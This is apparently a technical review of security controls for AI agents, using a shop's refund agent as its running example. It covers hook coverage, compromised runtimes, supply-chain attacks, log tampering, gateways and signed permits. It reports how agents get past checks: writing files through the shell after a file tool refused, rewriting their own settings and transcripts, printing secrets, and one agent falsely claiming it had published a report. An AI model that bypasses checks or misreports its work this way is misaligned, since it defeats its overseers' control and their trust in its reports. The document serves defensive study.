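Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started programs, used the network directly or read credentials. The basic gateway recorded decisions only for tool calls to remote servers. When the researchers also blocked direct network connections, they confirmed from the kernel's record that the block had stopped both direct network actions.

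Together, the permission system and a gateway evaluated all seven tool calls. In every run, the other eight actions took effect without being evaluated.

ActPlane had almost the opposite result. It allowed six actions, denied one by killing a program as it started, and missed eight. The misses were all seven tool calls and one direct network action, which fell into a documented gap in ActPlane's hooks. The 13 paths are therefore an upper limit for a control in the kernel, since a real product covers only the operations it has hooks for. ActPlane also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried.

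The permission system and gateway evaluated the seven tool calls, and ActPlane evaluated seven of the other eight actions, so all three controls together would probably have evaluated 14 of the 15. The researchers recommend combining layers this way but did not test the combination.

According to the derived table, the permission system checks programs that finish within a tool call, yet the actions that started programs went unchecked in every test run with that system. The table and the tests probably concern different paths. The derivation covers a program that the model requests and the dispatcher starts, such as a script that adds up the day's refunds. The test workload covered only four paths: remote tool calls, tool calls through a local server's input and output, direct operations by code in the runtime, and direct network connections. None of these starts a program through the dispatcher,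 so the runtime's code must have started the programs in the tests directly, as it did with Git in the coding agents.

The paper adds to the confusion by giving Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as an example of direct operations. The model requests those tools, so a permission system can check the request. The paper presumably distinguishes the request from the file operation that the tool's code then performs.

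The results for the 11 paths outside the workload, including every conditional one, come from reasoning about the designs. The researchers chose the mix of actions, so "eight of 15" doesn't estimate how often agents escape checks in practice. An agent that mostly calls tools would leave a smaller share unchecked. The fraction also differs from $s$ in the earlier formula, which counts only harmful actions. Coverage measures whether actions are checked, not whether they are judged correctly, so a gateway whose policy allows everything would have the same coverage as one with a careful policy.

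### Coverage and meaning

The kernel covers so many paths because programs need it to open files, start other programs and use the network. But a control that observes only kernel operations can't see most of a refund's details. If the runtime sends one refund of 40 euros and another of 4,000 over an encrypted connection, the control records the same program sending data to the same address twice. A check in the dispatcher would read the two amounts. The kernel control also observes unrelated programs on the machine and has to work out which operations belong to the agent.

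Records made by the application have the opposite weakness. *Agent-Warden* (2026) points out that they can omit activity by scripts that an agent creates or programs that run in the background. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the distance between the two views a "semantic gap". Their monitoring tool, *AgentSight*, reads the runtime's exchanges with the model before encryption and records kernel events separately. It then links the two using three clues: which program started which, whether the operation followed the model's response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether details such as filenames match. These clues can fail when an effect comes hours later. The tool added 2.9% to running time on average.

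Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, use labels instead. When the runtime sends a new prompt to the model, their tool numbers that interaction and passes the number to the programs, files and connections that the agent touches, so a file can still be traced to its origin the next day. This increased the running time of three coding tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels are wrong. A label also can't establish whether a customer was entitled to a refund, even if it identifies the conversation that led to it.

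The ActPlane study roughly indicates how often enforcing a rule requires semantic information that the kernel lacks. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 software projects. They judged that 83% concerned something a system could observe, including the 38% that require reading a file's contents, which ActPlane does not do. ActPlane can enforce 607 of the policies, or about 45%.

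Most of the observable policies were also incomplete as written. Only 26.4% named all the commands and files involved, while 64.2% required knowledge of the project and 9.4% required knowledge of the current task. "Run the full test suite before committing" is a typical case. The kernel can observe which programs start, but someone has to specify which command runs the tests.

ActPlane lets the agent fill in these details by writing the rules itself, since it has already read the project. This would be a poor way to restrain a hostile agent, so ActPlane separates the agent's rules from those that a more trusted party loads before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions but cannot weaken the earlier ones. The trusted party must therefore supply the details in advance for any rule that has to hold against the agent.

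Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 recorded coding tasks, 114 of which broke a rule. It detected 77.2% of the violations, against 34–40% for three checks at the tool-call boundary. The four systems did about equally well when a tool call broke the rule directly, and ActPlane's advantage came from cases where a script or another program broke it. These results are compatible with ActPlane's misses in *guardscope*, because ActPlane's guarantee covers only events that reach a configured hook.

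When ActPlane stated which rule the agent had broken and how to comply, the agent then complied in 97.7% of detected violations, compared with 31.4% when the kernel refused without explanation. ActPlane intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 tasks that broke no rule, mostly because the translated rules were too broad.

*AgentKernel* (2026) instead divides the work between a check and the kernel. The check first judges the request, using the agent's identity and the source of its inputs, and lists the operations the tool may perform. The kernel enforces that list from the moment the tool starts. This can stop a tool from doing more than its description states, but only if the extra effect requires a different kind of operation. In the earlier example, the refund function also issued a 20-euro voucher. If the refund and the voucher went through the same payment service, a list that permitted connections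 to that service would permit both.

### When a guard and a sandbox work together

Adding a second control can reopen a path that the first had closed. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, gave a coding agent small tasks, some of which involved uploading a status report. In the attack runs, a prompt injection in the project's files or in a tool's output told the agent to do something harmful, such as adding a secret to the upload. The researchers combined three controls:

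- A guard inspected each proposed tool call. For uploads, it approved or refused the destination.
- A sandbox restricted what a tool could reach while running. It protected certain files and blocked the network.
- A mediator outside the sandbox sent the uploads that the guard had approved, because the sandbox would otherwise have blocked them.

They measured harm from the files and uploads, not from the controls' logs. The table shows their two main experiments, which had 110 and 300 runs.

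| Controls | Harmful attack runs, first experiment | Harmful attack runs, second experiment | Ordinary tasks completed, first | Ordinary tasks completed, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 8 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
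| The same, with a filter for known secrets | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox stopped all the observed harm but also every legitimate upload. The mediator restored those uploads but also delivered secrets. The guard's placement was adequate because it had access to each upload's contents, but its rule tested only the destination. *guardscope* counts those uploads as checked.

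The second experiment also shows what the sandbox contributed. With the guard alone, four of the harmful runs leaked a secret and two changed a protected file. With all three controls, the four leaks still occurred but the file changes did not. The sandbox prevented those changes because it controlled the file that the operation reached, while the guard checked the file named in the request.

Singh and Srinivasa found a similar pattern in 80 runs with two existing products, SafeAgents as the guard and OpenShell as the sandbox. Among attack runs with a usable result, harm occurred in four of eight with the guard, none of 12 with the sandbox, none of nine with both, and two of seven when a mediator sent the uploads. Twelve runs had no usable result because the guard's language-model judge failed, apparently after running out of space for its answer. If all the missing mediator runs had been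 harmful, harm would have occurred in seven of 12. The experiments used one model, tasks the researchers wrote, and two repeats of each, so they show that the problem can occur but don't establish how common it is.

The researchers then had the mediator approve the exact contents of an upload as well as its destination. This stopped both attacks in a 12-run experiment, but it also rejected both legitimate uploads because of a difference in how a line break was written. After all four refusals, the agent claimed it had published the report. In four further runs, a more tolerant version accepted both legitimate uploads and still rejected both attacks.

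That rule covered only one fixed public message and would be hard to extend to free-text reports. A refund is easier to check because it has only a few fields, which the gateway could compare with the shop's records.

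## What a compromised runtime does to a check

The gaps in coverage described so far appeared in runtimes whose own code was intact. An attacker who gets code into the runtime, or onto the same machine, causes more damage, and how much depends on what the attacker controls. The phrase "the host is compromised" hides these differences, so it helps to separate five situations:

1. The model makes a mistake. It refunds order 1128 when the customer wrote about order 1182, and nobody hostile is involved.
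2. An attacker steers the model with planted text, for example on a courier's tracking page. The attacker influences which tool calls the model proposes, but the runtime's own code still handles them.
3. The attacker's code runs as a separate program under the runtime's user account. It can read and write whatever that account can.
4. The attacker's code runs inside the runtime process, for example in a library that the runtime loads.
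5. The attacker has administrator rights on the host, the machine that runs the runtime.

An attacker whose code runs under the same account as the runtime can often get inside it by changing a file that the runtime loads at its next start.

### What survives in each situation

A working check gives the shop three guarantees: its blocks take effect, its rules stay as the operator wrote them, and the records it has already written stay unchanged. The table shows which of them survive. It assumes that each check judges correctly, that the agent has a refund tool but no shell for running commands, and that the shop has set up the checks as follows:

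- The in-process check keeps its settings and log in files that the runtime's account can write.
- The advisory service and the check at the tool run on other machines with their own administrators. The check at the tool controls the only key that can pay refunds.
- Only the host's administrator can change the rules or the log of the kernel-level check.

| Situation | In-process check | Separate advisory service | Check at the tool | Kernel-level check |
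|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken model | All three (tested in part) | All three (reasoning) | All three (reasoning) | All three (tested in part) |
| Model steered by planted text | All three (tested in part) | All three (tested in part) | All three (tested in part) | All three (reasoning) |
| Code under the same account | None (tested in part) | Rules and records (reasoning) | All three (reasoning) | All three, if the rules cover the program (reasoning) |
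| Code inside the runtime | None (tested in part) | Rules and records (reasoning) | All three (reasoning) | All three (tested in part) |
| Administrator of the host | None (reasoning) | Rules and records (reasoning) | All three (reasoning) | None (reasoning) |

The kernel column covers only file, program and network operations, because a control in the kernel can't read the amount in an encrypted refund request.

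In the first two rows, the model can only propose tool calls. It has no access to the check's rules or records, and an intact runtime follows the verdict, so all the guarantees hold for actions that reach the check. Studies described earlier test parts of this, with the ActPlane study covering mistakes and Singh and Srinivasa's experiments and the AEGIS suite covering attacks. However, planted text can reach the check's input, and Ray's experiment showed how easily wording can sway a judge model. The guarantees therefore depend heavily on the assumption that the check judges correctly.

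Code running under the same account can rewrite the in-process check's rules, edit its log, and use the payment key without going through the runtime. The advisory service keeps its rules and old records because they are on another machine, but the attacker's program can act without requesting a verdict from it. The check at the tool still blocks forbidden refunds because the program can't get the payment key. The kernel-level check also holds, since changing it takes administrator rights. But if its rules apply only to the agent and the programs the agent starts, they won't cover a program started some other way.

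Code inside the runtime leaves the same guarantees in place. In *guardscope*'s test runs, the permission system missed the actions by the runtime's own code, while ActPlane evaluated most of them. The actions were harmless and scripted, so the runs show which checks such actions reach, but not whether a check can resist an attacker.

An administrator can also unload the kernel-level check and edit its log. The two checks on other machines are unaffected, because administrator rights on one machine give no rights on another.

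Even "all three" doesn't prevent every fraud. If the rules allow refunds up to 100 euros, a hostile runtime can request 99 euros on one genuine order after another. If a rule depends on an order date that the runtime supplies, the runtime can supply a false date that satisfies the rule. The check at the tool ensures that every refund passes its rules, but not that every customer was owed the money.

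### One owner inside the process

An operating system keeps processes apart, but it normally puts no barrier between the parts of a single process. The check, its settings, its credentials and its log all belong to the same process, so hostile code running there can do anything to them that the check can. It can ignore or replace the classifier's verdict, so it doesn't need to fool the classifier.

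A defence against a compromised runtime has to keep some part of itself, such as a signing key, where the process can't reach it. Adding more protection inside the process doesn't solve the problem, because hostile code could alter the check's verification of its own code, and a key used to sign the check's log would be in the same memory as the hostile code.

Caller authentication still succeeds in this situation because, as with the altered runtime described earlier, the hostile code can use the genuine key.

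Software marketplaces have the same problem with identity, because a genuine publisher can still ship harmful code. JetBrains, which makes code editors, remotely disabled 15 malicious AI plugins in June 2026 and then reminded users that its verified badge confirms that a publisher's profile is authentic.

### An agent compared with an operating system

Operating systems have dealt with hostile programs for decades, so they are a useful standard for judging what protection agents lack. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in agents. (Ring 0 is the processor's most privileged mode.) They searched product documentation, source code and the research literature, and sorted the mechanisms like this:

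| Result | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Equivalent in agents | 11 |
| Present, but its protection depends on the model or on a check that another path avoids | 26 |
| Present, but works differently | 14 |
| Missing | 65 |

Agents have the functions of an operating system, such as managing files and starting programs, but few of its protections. Only four of the 11 equivalents are protections, and all four act at the boundary between the agent and its host.

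The counts are less precise than they look. Li and colleagues reached 84 of the 116 verdicts by analysis alone, and "missing" means only that they found no counterpart. The list also gives every mechanism equal weight, so the lack of a debugger counts as much as the lack of a trustworthy log.

The researchers ran thirteen experiments on three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) to test some of the verdicts. The experiments covered 25 mechanisms, chosen because their behavior was unclear from the documentation. Sixteen results matched the analysis and seven made it more precise. The other two showed that mechanisms that had seemed to be missing existed in a weak form.

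In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls directly, which shows whether the runtime would stop an action regardless of the model's choices. In others, a real model chose the actions, with five runs per case. Even when all five runs gave the same result, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate extended down to 57%. The experiments also used a single model and fixed product versions, so they are better evidence of where the products enforce a boundary than of how often agents cross it.

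One permission monitor built on a language model denied permission when it got no usable answer. But it shared a trust domain with the agent it judged, so anyone who controlled the agent could influence the monitor too.

The researchers also rate defences against Anderson's requirements and mark hooks that intercept tool calls as tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. This rating is too generous if the runtime is compromised, because a hook runs only when the runtime calls it. The rating is doubtful even against the model. In the experiments, all three agents could write to their own settings files in the mode that skips permission prompts. The researchers didn't test whether the products then adopted the changed settings, and they acknowledge that a hook protects only the paths it covers.

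### How a shell turns text into code

The table is for an agent without a shell. With a shell tool, the model can run arbitrary commands, usually under the runtime's own account. An attacker who can only plant text can then get a program running under that account without exploiting any flaw in the runtime. If that happens, the in-process check loses all its guarantees.

Monperrus (2026) points out in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* that shell access also makes coding agents productive, because they can install software and run tests without waiting for a person. A check can evaluate the command that starts a script, but not what the script does later.

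Li and colleagues show that an agent can get around a check even when no attacker is involved. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in the mode that skips permission prompts, but a shell command could write there. A real model given the task wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

Secrets are just as exposed. In all three products, a program could read the environment variables of another program running under the same account, and developers often store API keys in those variables. When the researchers asked the agents to read such a secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four, while Gemini CLI's agent masked it every time. The runtimes gave all three agents the same access, and masking depended on the model's behavior, so the shop shouldn't rely on it.

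The shop can run shell commands under a second account, or in a sandbox that can't read the payment key or write to the check's files. Planted text may still lead the model to run a harmful script, but the script won't have the runtime's permissions, so it will have much less to steal or alter.

### How hostile code gets in

An attacker can get hostile code onto the shop's machine without breaking in if the shop installs it. A runtime depends on libraries, plugins and updates written by other people, together called its software supply chain. A plugin's scripts usually run as separate programs under the user's account, while a library runs inside the process that loads it.

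Red Hat (2026) warns that no part of a Claude Code plugin runs in a sandbox and that every component has all the user's permissions. The user agrees only to install the plugin, but trust then passes along a chain in which a skill (a package of instructions for the agent) invokes a command, the command calls a script, and the script contacts a tool server.

One safeguard is to pin a plugin to a reviewed version, usually with a Git hash that identifies that exact version. In May 2026, the security company AIR found that four coding agents requested the pinned version from Git but never verified that they had received it. The owner of a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the agent reported that the pin was intact. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) describes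 it and quotes AIR's findings.

Automatic updates made the flaw worse. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace moved a pin to a newer version, different code could reach users who already had the plugin installed, without any action on their part. The fix is to compare the version Git delivered with the pin and refuse to load the plugin if they differ.

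| Agent | Response as of 18 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix from Microsoft |
| Gemini CLI | Google retired the product instead of fixing it |

GitHub said its own platform blocks the misleading names the flaw depends on, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. AIR replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. AIR has the better argument, because the agent decides on the user's machine which code to load, so a marketplace or hosting service can't guarantee what gets loaded.

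AIR, which built working exploits against all four agents, calls the whole attack "proven end to end". In separate research, it found that someone had taken over 925 skills from their maintainers, and that these skills reached 134,000 agents. These findings show that each step is possible, but not that anyone has combined the steps against real users.

The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 reached the public. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from many applications to different language models. It can also run guardrails and apply tool permissions, so for some organizations it both carries requests to the model and runs the checks. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), an attacker published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public library of Python packages, on March 24. They were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. FutureSearch, the company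 that first reported the problem to PyPI, gives its account in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

The malicious code was in the gateway's own server program. It collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to the attacker. LiteLLM's findings don't suggest that it changed any verdicts, but code in that position could have. If the shop's checks ran in the gateway, running the gateway on a separate machine would not have protected them, because the hostile code would have been in the check.

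Reading LiteLLM's public source code would not have revealed the attack, because the repository was clean and the attacker apparently uploaded the malicious packages directly to PyPI. LiteLLM believes the attacker got in through a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner used in its release process. A security tool can thus become part of a company's trusted computing base. Users of the official Docker image, a packaged copy of the gateway, were not affected because the image pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

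LiteLLM then strengthened its release process and began signing its Docker images. On October 21 it was compromised again, and LiteLLM reports that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version. The signature correctly showed that the version came from LiteLLM's pipeline, but the attacker was using that pipeline.

*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes malicious packages that add start-up hooks to Claude Code's settings, so their code runs again after the user has uninstalled them. Trent also summarises an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September. The attacker hijacked a session with an AI coding assistant, which recommended a poisoned package. After someone installed it, the attacker stole credentials and released a worm that spread across roughly 100 of the victim's repositories.

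### What happens to the log

After an attack like this, the shop can't be sure which refunds were genuine if the runtime kept the only log, because the attacker could have added, changed or deleted entries. Coding agents have this weakness even when nobody has altered their code. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session transcripts when run in the mode that skips permission prompts.

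A false entry can also affect what the agent does next. When a user resumed a session, each of the three products loaded a forged record as if the user had written it, in all eight of its runs. None of the products verified where the saved file's contents came from. One repair is to keep an authentication tag for the transcript, computed with a key that the agent's tools can't read, and to refuse a transcript that fails verification.

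A hash chain can reveal changes to old entries. If $r_i$ is the $i$th record, the logger computes

$$h_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

so each hash depends on all the records before it. On its own, this gives little protection against a hostile runtime, which can change a record and recompute every later hash. But suppose the runtime sends $h_{500}$ to another machine at 10:00 and the attacker takes over at 10:04. If the attacker changes any of the first 500 records, the chain will no longer produce the stored hash. Records written after 10:00 have no such protection.

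Sending the full records is usually better than sending only a hash, because a hash can show that someone changed the log but can't restore what it contained. Li and colleagues recommend keeping an append-only log of every tool call outside the agent, so that the runtime can add records but can't change or delete old ones. A compromised runtime can still add false records, so the log is most useful for the period before the compromise.

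For the period afterwards, the shop needs records that the runtime didn't write. Suppose the classifier's log shows 200 approved refunds worth 6,000 euros, while the payment service has paid 201 refunds worth 10,000. The shop matches them by order number and finds that an approved refund of 40 euros went out as 4,000 and that an unapproved refund of 40 euros was also paid, which together explain the whole difference. The comparison would not expose a refund that the attacker had justified with a false story, because the approval and the payment would match.

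Logs also need protection because they can contain secrets. In March, LiteLLM disclosed a fault that could copy a request's credentials into its guardrail logs in plain text. Anyone who can read a log of full requests may therefore be able to impersonate the runtime.

### Whether a compromised host defeats everything anyway

If a shop's host is compromised, the shop cannot rely on any check on that machine against its administrator, and the attacker may have any secret stored there. One could object that this planning therefore does not matter. That objection is right about the host, and it is a fair warning against buying one in-process check after another.

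But the host is only one part of the system. The attacker wants money from the payment service, which runs elsewhere, so the damage depends largely on which requests that service accepts. If the runtime's credential allows only 2,000 euros of refunds in any 24 hours, an attacker who goes unnoticed for three days can take at most 6,000. If the credential also allows transfers to suppliers, the loss could be far larger.

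Separate credentials also make recovery easier. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the system as compromised and replace it. If the machine holds only a limited refund key, the shop has one key to replace. If it also stores the keys for the customer database and the backups, the shop must replace those too and work out whether anyone used them.

Running the check on a separate machine preserves its rules, its history and its copy of the shop's order records only if the attacker can't take over both machines in the same way. A shared administrator password or a poisoned package installed on both would undo the separation. FutureSearch found that the LiteLLM malware could spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines under common management. A runtime and a check in separate containers on the same cluster may therefore be less independent than they appear.

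Outside logs don't stop a theft, but they can shorten it and limit the cleanup. If the shop compares approvals with payments every hour, it can notice an unapproved refund the same day and cancel the key. If its records from before 10:00 are intact, it can concentrate on the refunds made since then instead of checking every refund from the past year.

The objection also doesn't cover attackers who get only partial control. Plugin4Shell gave an attacker the permissions of the user who ran the agent, and on a well-managed machine that user is not an administrator. A kernel-level check could still restrict the attacker's code, and a payment key under another account could remain inaccessible to it. The attacker might still become an administrator, but that requires another flaw or a careless setting, and the attempt may leave traces.

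## Enforcing the verdict outside the runtime

A check at the tool still works if the runtime is compromised, because the runtime doesn't have the payment key. To get this protection, the shop has to change who can issue a refund. The runtime originally requested a verdict and then issued the refund itself. After the change, it can only request the verdict, and a gateway or the payment service rejects any refund that the check has not approved.

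### Taking away the key and the route

For the refund agent, the change takes six steps:

1. The shop obtains a new payment key, stores it only in the gateway and cancels the old key. Deleting the runtime's copy of the old key would not be enough, because backups and logs may contain others.
2. The shop removes any permission that would let the runtime fetch the new key or create another one.
3. It blocks network connections from the runtime's machine to the payment service.
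4. It gives the runtime a credential for the gateway, with permission to request refunds but not to change the policy.
5. The gateway writes each payment request itself, using the order number and amount it has judged. If it only added the key to whatever the runtime sent, a field that the gateway had ignored could change the payment.
6. The gateway returns the result without the key. Error messages need care, because some services repeat parts of the request in them.

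The shop should then try to issue a refund from the runtime's machine without going through the gateway, using every credential it can find there. The attempt should fail.

Steps 1 and 3 protect against different mistakes. A request without a valid key fails wherever it comes from. The network block covers only one machine, but it stops requests from there, even those that use a credential someone forgot to cancel.

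*Kairos* leaves the agent's credentials inside its virtual machine and relies on a proxy on the host, which everything the agent sends has to pass through. This suits closed-source agents, which customers can't rewrite to work without a key. However, a key copied out of the virtual machine could still work elsewhere, so removing the key is safer where possible.

### A gateway with two sets of rules

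Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe a gateway that keeps the credential on its own side. A connector translates each tool call into an action, a resource and named fields, so the rules can refer to a refund and its amount instead of a raw web request.

The data owner's rules limit what any agent may do, and the developer of a particular agent can only lower that limit. Suppose the shop's finance team allows refunds of up to 100 euros and the agent's developer sets a limit of 50. The limit in force is $\min(100, 50) = 50$. If the developer writes 500 instead, the limit is 100, so an attacker who controls the developer's rules still can't exceed the finance team's limit.

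The gateway can also narrow a search, remove fields from a tool's response, or hold a call until a person approves it. For example, when the agent looks up order 1182, the gateway could leave out the customer's bank details.

Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version on 71 tasks, using imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two products for tracking work and support requests. The whole experiment had 3,621 runs across four models. The main comparison was between agents given six written rules about handling data and agents given the same rules plus the gateway. A run failed if protected data reached the model, if a protected value appeared in the final answer, or if a forbidden change went through. The failure rate was 57.6% with the rules alone and 0.2% with the gateway added. When every family of similar tasks counted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points, with a 95%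 confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9.

Most of these failures exposed data. Forbidden changes, the closest equivalent of a bad refund, fell from 5.5% of runs to none. In another comparison on one of the models, a second model reviewed the agent's messages instead. Failures remained in 58.6% of runs because the reviewer read the messages only after the tools had acted.

The share of tasks the agents completed fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of this drop was intended, since 12 of the 71 tasks involved a request that the policy refused or held for approval. On the five tasks the gateway should have let through unchanged, agents with the gateway completed the work in 90.0% of runs. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that five tasks are too few to estimate how often the gateway would obstruct ordinary work.

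In 20 of the tasks, another model kept pressing the agent to break the rules and adapted to its replies. This attacking model succeeded in 173 of 231 completed runs without the gateway and in 2 of 227 with it. But it could only talk to the agent and did not attack the connectors. No run involved a hostile runtime, so the argument that the gateway would protect against one is based on its design, not on these results.

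### Holding an action until more is known

Kairos can delay its verdict on an action, whereas a gateway that must answer immediately has to judge the action before its consequences are visible. Its policy releases an action if the values that control it, such as a recipient or an address, come from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It refuses actions that a rule forbids and holds the rest.

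While the monitor holds an action, the agent keeps working. File changes go into a temporary layer that only the agent can read. If the agent sends a request that changes something elsewhere, such as a refund, the proxy keeps the request and returns a stand-in result. Before anything becomes irreversible, a separate language model or a person reviews the held actions together with what the agent did next. If the reviewer refuses them, the monitor discards the changes and tells the agent, which would otherwise continue as if the refund had gone through. Requests that fetch information can't wait because the agent needs the answer, so the reviewer approves or refuses them before the proxy sends them.

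The Kairos paper tests this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 prompt-injection cases. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it, and the reviewing model wrongly refused only one action in the ordinary runs. When the monitor instead refused every action it would otherwise have held for review, attacks were about as rare as before, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The fixed policy therefore provided most of the security, and holding actions for review made the system usable.

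Long tasks are harder to complete. In 560 attack cases built on open-ended tasks, only 1.7% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 37.1% of the users' tasks, compared with a published figure of 55.5% for an undefended agent. Agents that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usual success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%, because later steps often depended on the held actions.

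These benchmarks simulate their tools, so the researchers replaced the virtual machine's boundary with an adapter that passed on each tool's name and arguments. The real boundary handles file operations and network requests, which are less informative than tool names and arguments. The results are therefore good evidence about the policy and the reviewer, but weaker evidence about the complete system.

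### A permit for one refund

A gateway with the payment key has to carry every refund. A permit separates the decision from the payment. After the check approves the refund on order 1182, it signs a short record and gives it to the runtime, which presents it to the payment service:

- caller: refund-runtime
- user: customer 5521
- tool: the payment service's refund function
- arguments: a hash of "order 1182, 40 euros"
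- policy version: 7
- nonce: a fresh random number
- expiry: 7 October 2026, 09:16:00 UTC

The check signs permits with a private key, so the payment service can verify them but not create them. If an outside payment company is unwilling to verify one shop's permits, the shop can run its own small refund service, which holds the payment key and verifies permits before it pays.

Suppose a request with arguments $a$ arrives at time $t$ from caller $c'$ for tool $\tau'$. Let the permit name caller $c$, tool $\tau$, argument hash $h$, policy version $v$, nonce $n$ and expiry $e$. The payment service applies this rule:

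$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{pay} \iff\ & \text{signature valid} \land c = c' \land \tau = \tau' \\
& \land\ h = \mathrm{SHA256}(\mathrm{enc}(a)) \\
& \land\ v \ge v_{\min} \land t < e \land n \notin N
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\mathrm{enc}$ is an agreed way of writing the arguments as bytes, $v_{\min}$ is the oldest acceptable policy version, and $N$ is the set of nonces already used. The service takes $c'$ from the caller's certificate, not from the request. The service usually can't confirm who the customer is, so the check must do that before signing. The user field records whose refund the check approved.

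| What arrives | Why the payment service refuses |
|---|---|
| The permit for 40 euros with a request for 4,000 | The hash of the new arguments doesn't match $h$, and replacing $h$ would invalidate the signature |
| The same permit a second time | Its nonce is already in $N$ |
| The permit at 09:20 | It expired at 09:16 |
| A copy of the permit from the backup runtime | The certificate names the backup runtime, but the permit names refund-runtime |
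| A permit issued under policy version 7 after the shop has made version 8 the minimum | $v$ is less than $v_{\min}$ |

A payment service that compares hashes would therefore have stopped the helper function that multiplied an approved amount by 100.

Nonces also handle the case where the networking code sent one refund twice. The second request carries the same permit, so the payment service can return the earlier result without paying again. To do this safely, the service must record the nonce and the payment in a single step. If it recorded the nonce first and crashed before paying, the customer would get nothing and the permit would be useless. If it paid first and crashed before recording the nonce, a retry could pay twice.

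When a refund needs a person's approval, the check should issue the permit only after that person approves, and only for the exact refund they reviewed. Millstone and colleagues report that their production system ties each approval to a hash of the request, the person who decided and the policy version, but their experiments did not cover this. The released prototype holds a call but never carries it out after approval. It also omits parts of the request from the stored record and doesn't cancel a pending request when the policy changes.

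### One encoding for the arguments

A hash function works on bytes, and programs can write the same refund in many ways. One program might write the amount as 40 and another as 40.00, or put the order number after the amount. The hashes would then differ, and the payment service would refuse a valid refund. In the upload experiments described earlier, the mediator rejected legitimate reports because of a line break.

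The opposite error, in which two different requests produce the same hash, is more dangerous. If a programmer hashes the order number joined directly to the amount, a refund of 40 euros on order 1182 and a refund of 240 euros on order 118 both become "118240". A permit for the first refund would also be valid for the second. Two programs can also read the same bytes differently. If a message contains two amounts, the check might use the first and the payment service the last.

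The shop therefore needs a canonical encoding, a rule that gives each refund exactly one sequence of bytes. The rule could name every field, fix their order, write amounts as whole cents with a currency, and reject duplicate or unknown fields. The payment service should pay from the values it decoded and hashed, not from a second copy elsewhere in the request.

Even a perfect encoding fixes only an identifier, not the data it refers to. If someone changes the bank account attached to order 1182 after the check has signed the permit, the arguments and the hash stay the same, but the refund goes to another person. The permit should also include the account, or the payment service should send refunds only to the original payment method.

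### How tokens performed in tests

The closest published test of permits is in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026). Leong gave agents a tool for deleting files and used two controls. The model could read a record from the agent's memory only if the record carried a valid signature. Every deletion needed a capability token, a signed permission for one tool and one folder, with an expiry time.

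The sandbox experiment had 1,350 trials with three models. In 750, the record was forged, altered, out of date, reused or unsigned, and the software rejected all 750 before calling a model. In the other 600, the model could propose deletions. The models tried 83 times to delete something outside the token's folder, and the software refused every attempt. These trials tested fixed rules, so they show that the code did what its author intended, but not that it would resist an attacker looking for new flaws.

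In 34 of the 83 attempts, the path was inside the permitted folder but led through a link to a place outside it. A check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34. The software followed each link before checking the path, and refused them. In a separate set of tests, the software accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future because it computed a negative age and treated the record as fresh. Leong fixed this by rejecting records dated more than five seconds ahead.

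A variant of the token also contained a nonce and a hash of the arguments. Leong replayed 452 of these tokens immediately after their first use, and the software refused them all. The test took place within one running program, so it doesn't show that the list of used nonces would survive a restart. Leong also did not test whether the bytes the software signs can differ from the values it later reads.

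The runtime issued the tokens in these tests, so the controls were outside the model but not outside the runtime. The tests are evidence that the permit mechanism works, but they don't test a hostile runtime. None of the experiments by Leong, by Millstone and colleagues or on Kairos used a permit with all seven fields. Leong's October revision withdrew several claims from the August version. It was released without code or data, so other researchers can't yet rerun the tests.

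### An honest permit for a dishonest reason

A valid permit shows that the check approved a refund, but the check may have relied on false information. Suppose the shop allows refunds of up to 100 euros for damaged parcels. A compromised runtime reports that customer 5521, whose account the attacker controls, has complained about a broken lamp worth 90 euros. The complaint is invented. The runtime authenticates correctly, and the check finds a genuine order and an acceptable reason, so it signs a permit. Since nobody forged or altered anything after the false report, the payment service successfully verifies every field and pays.

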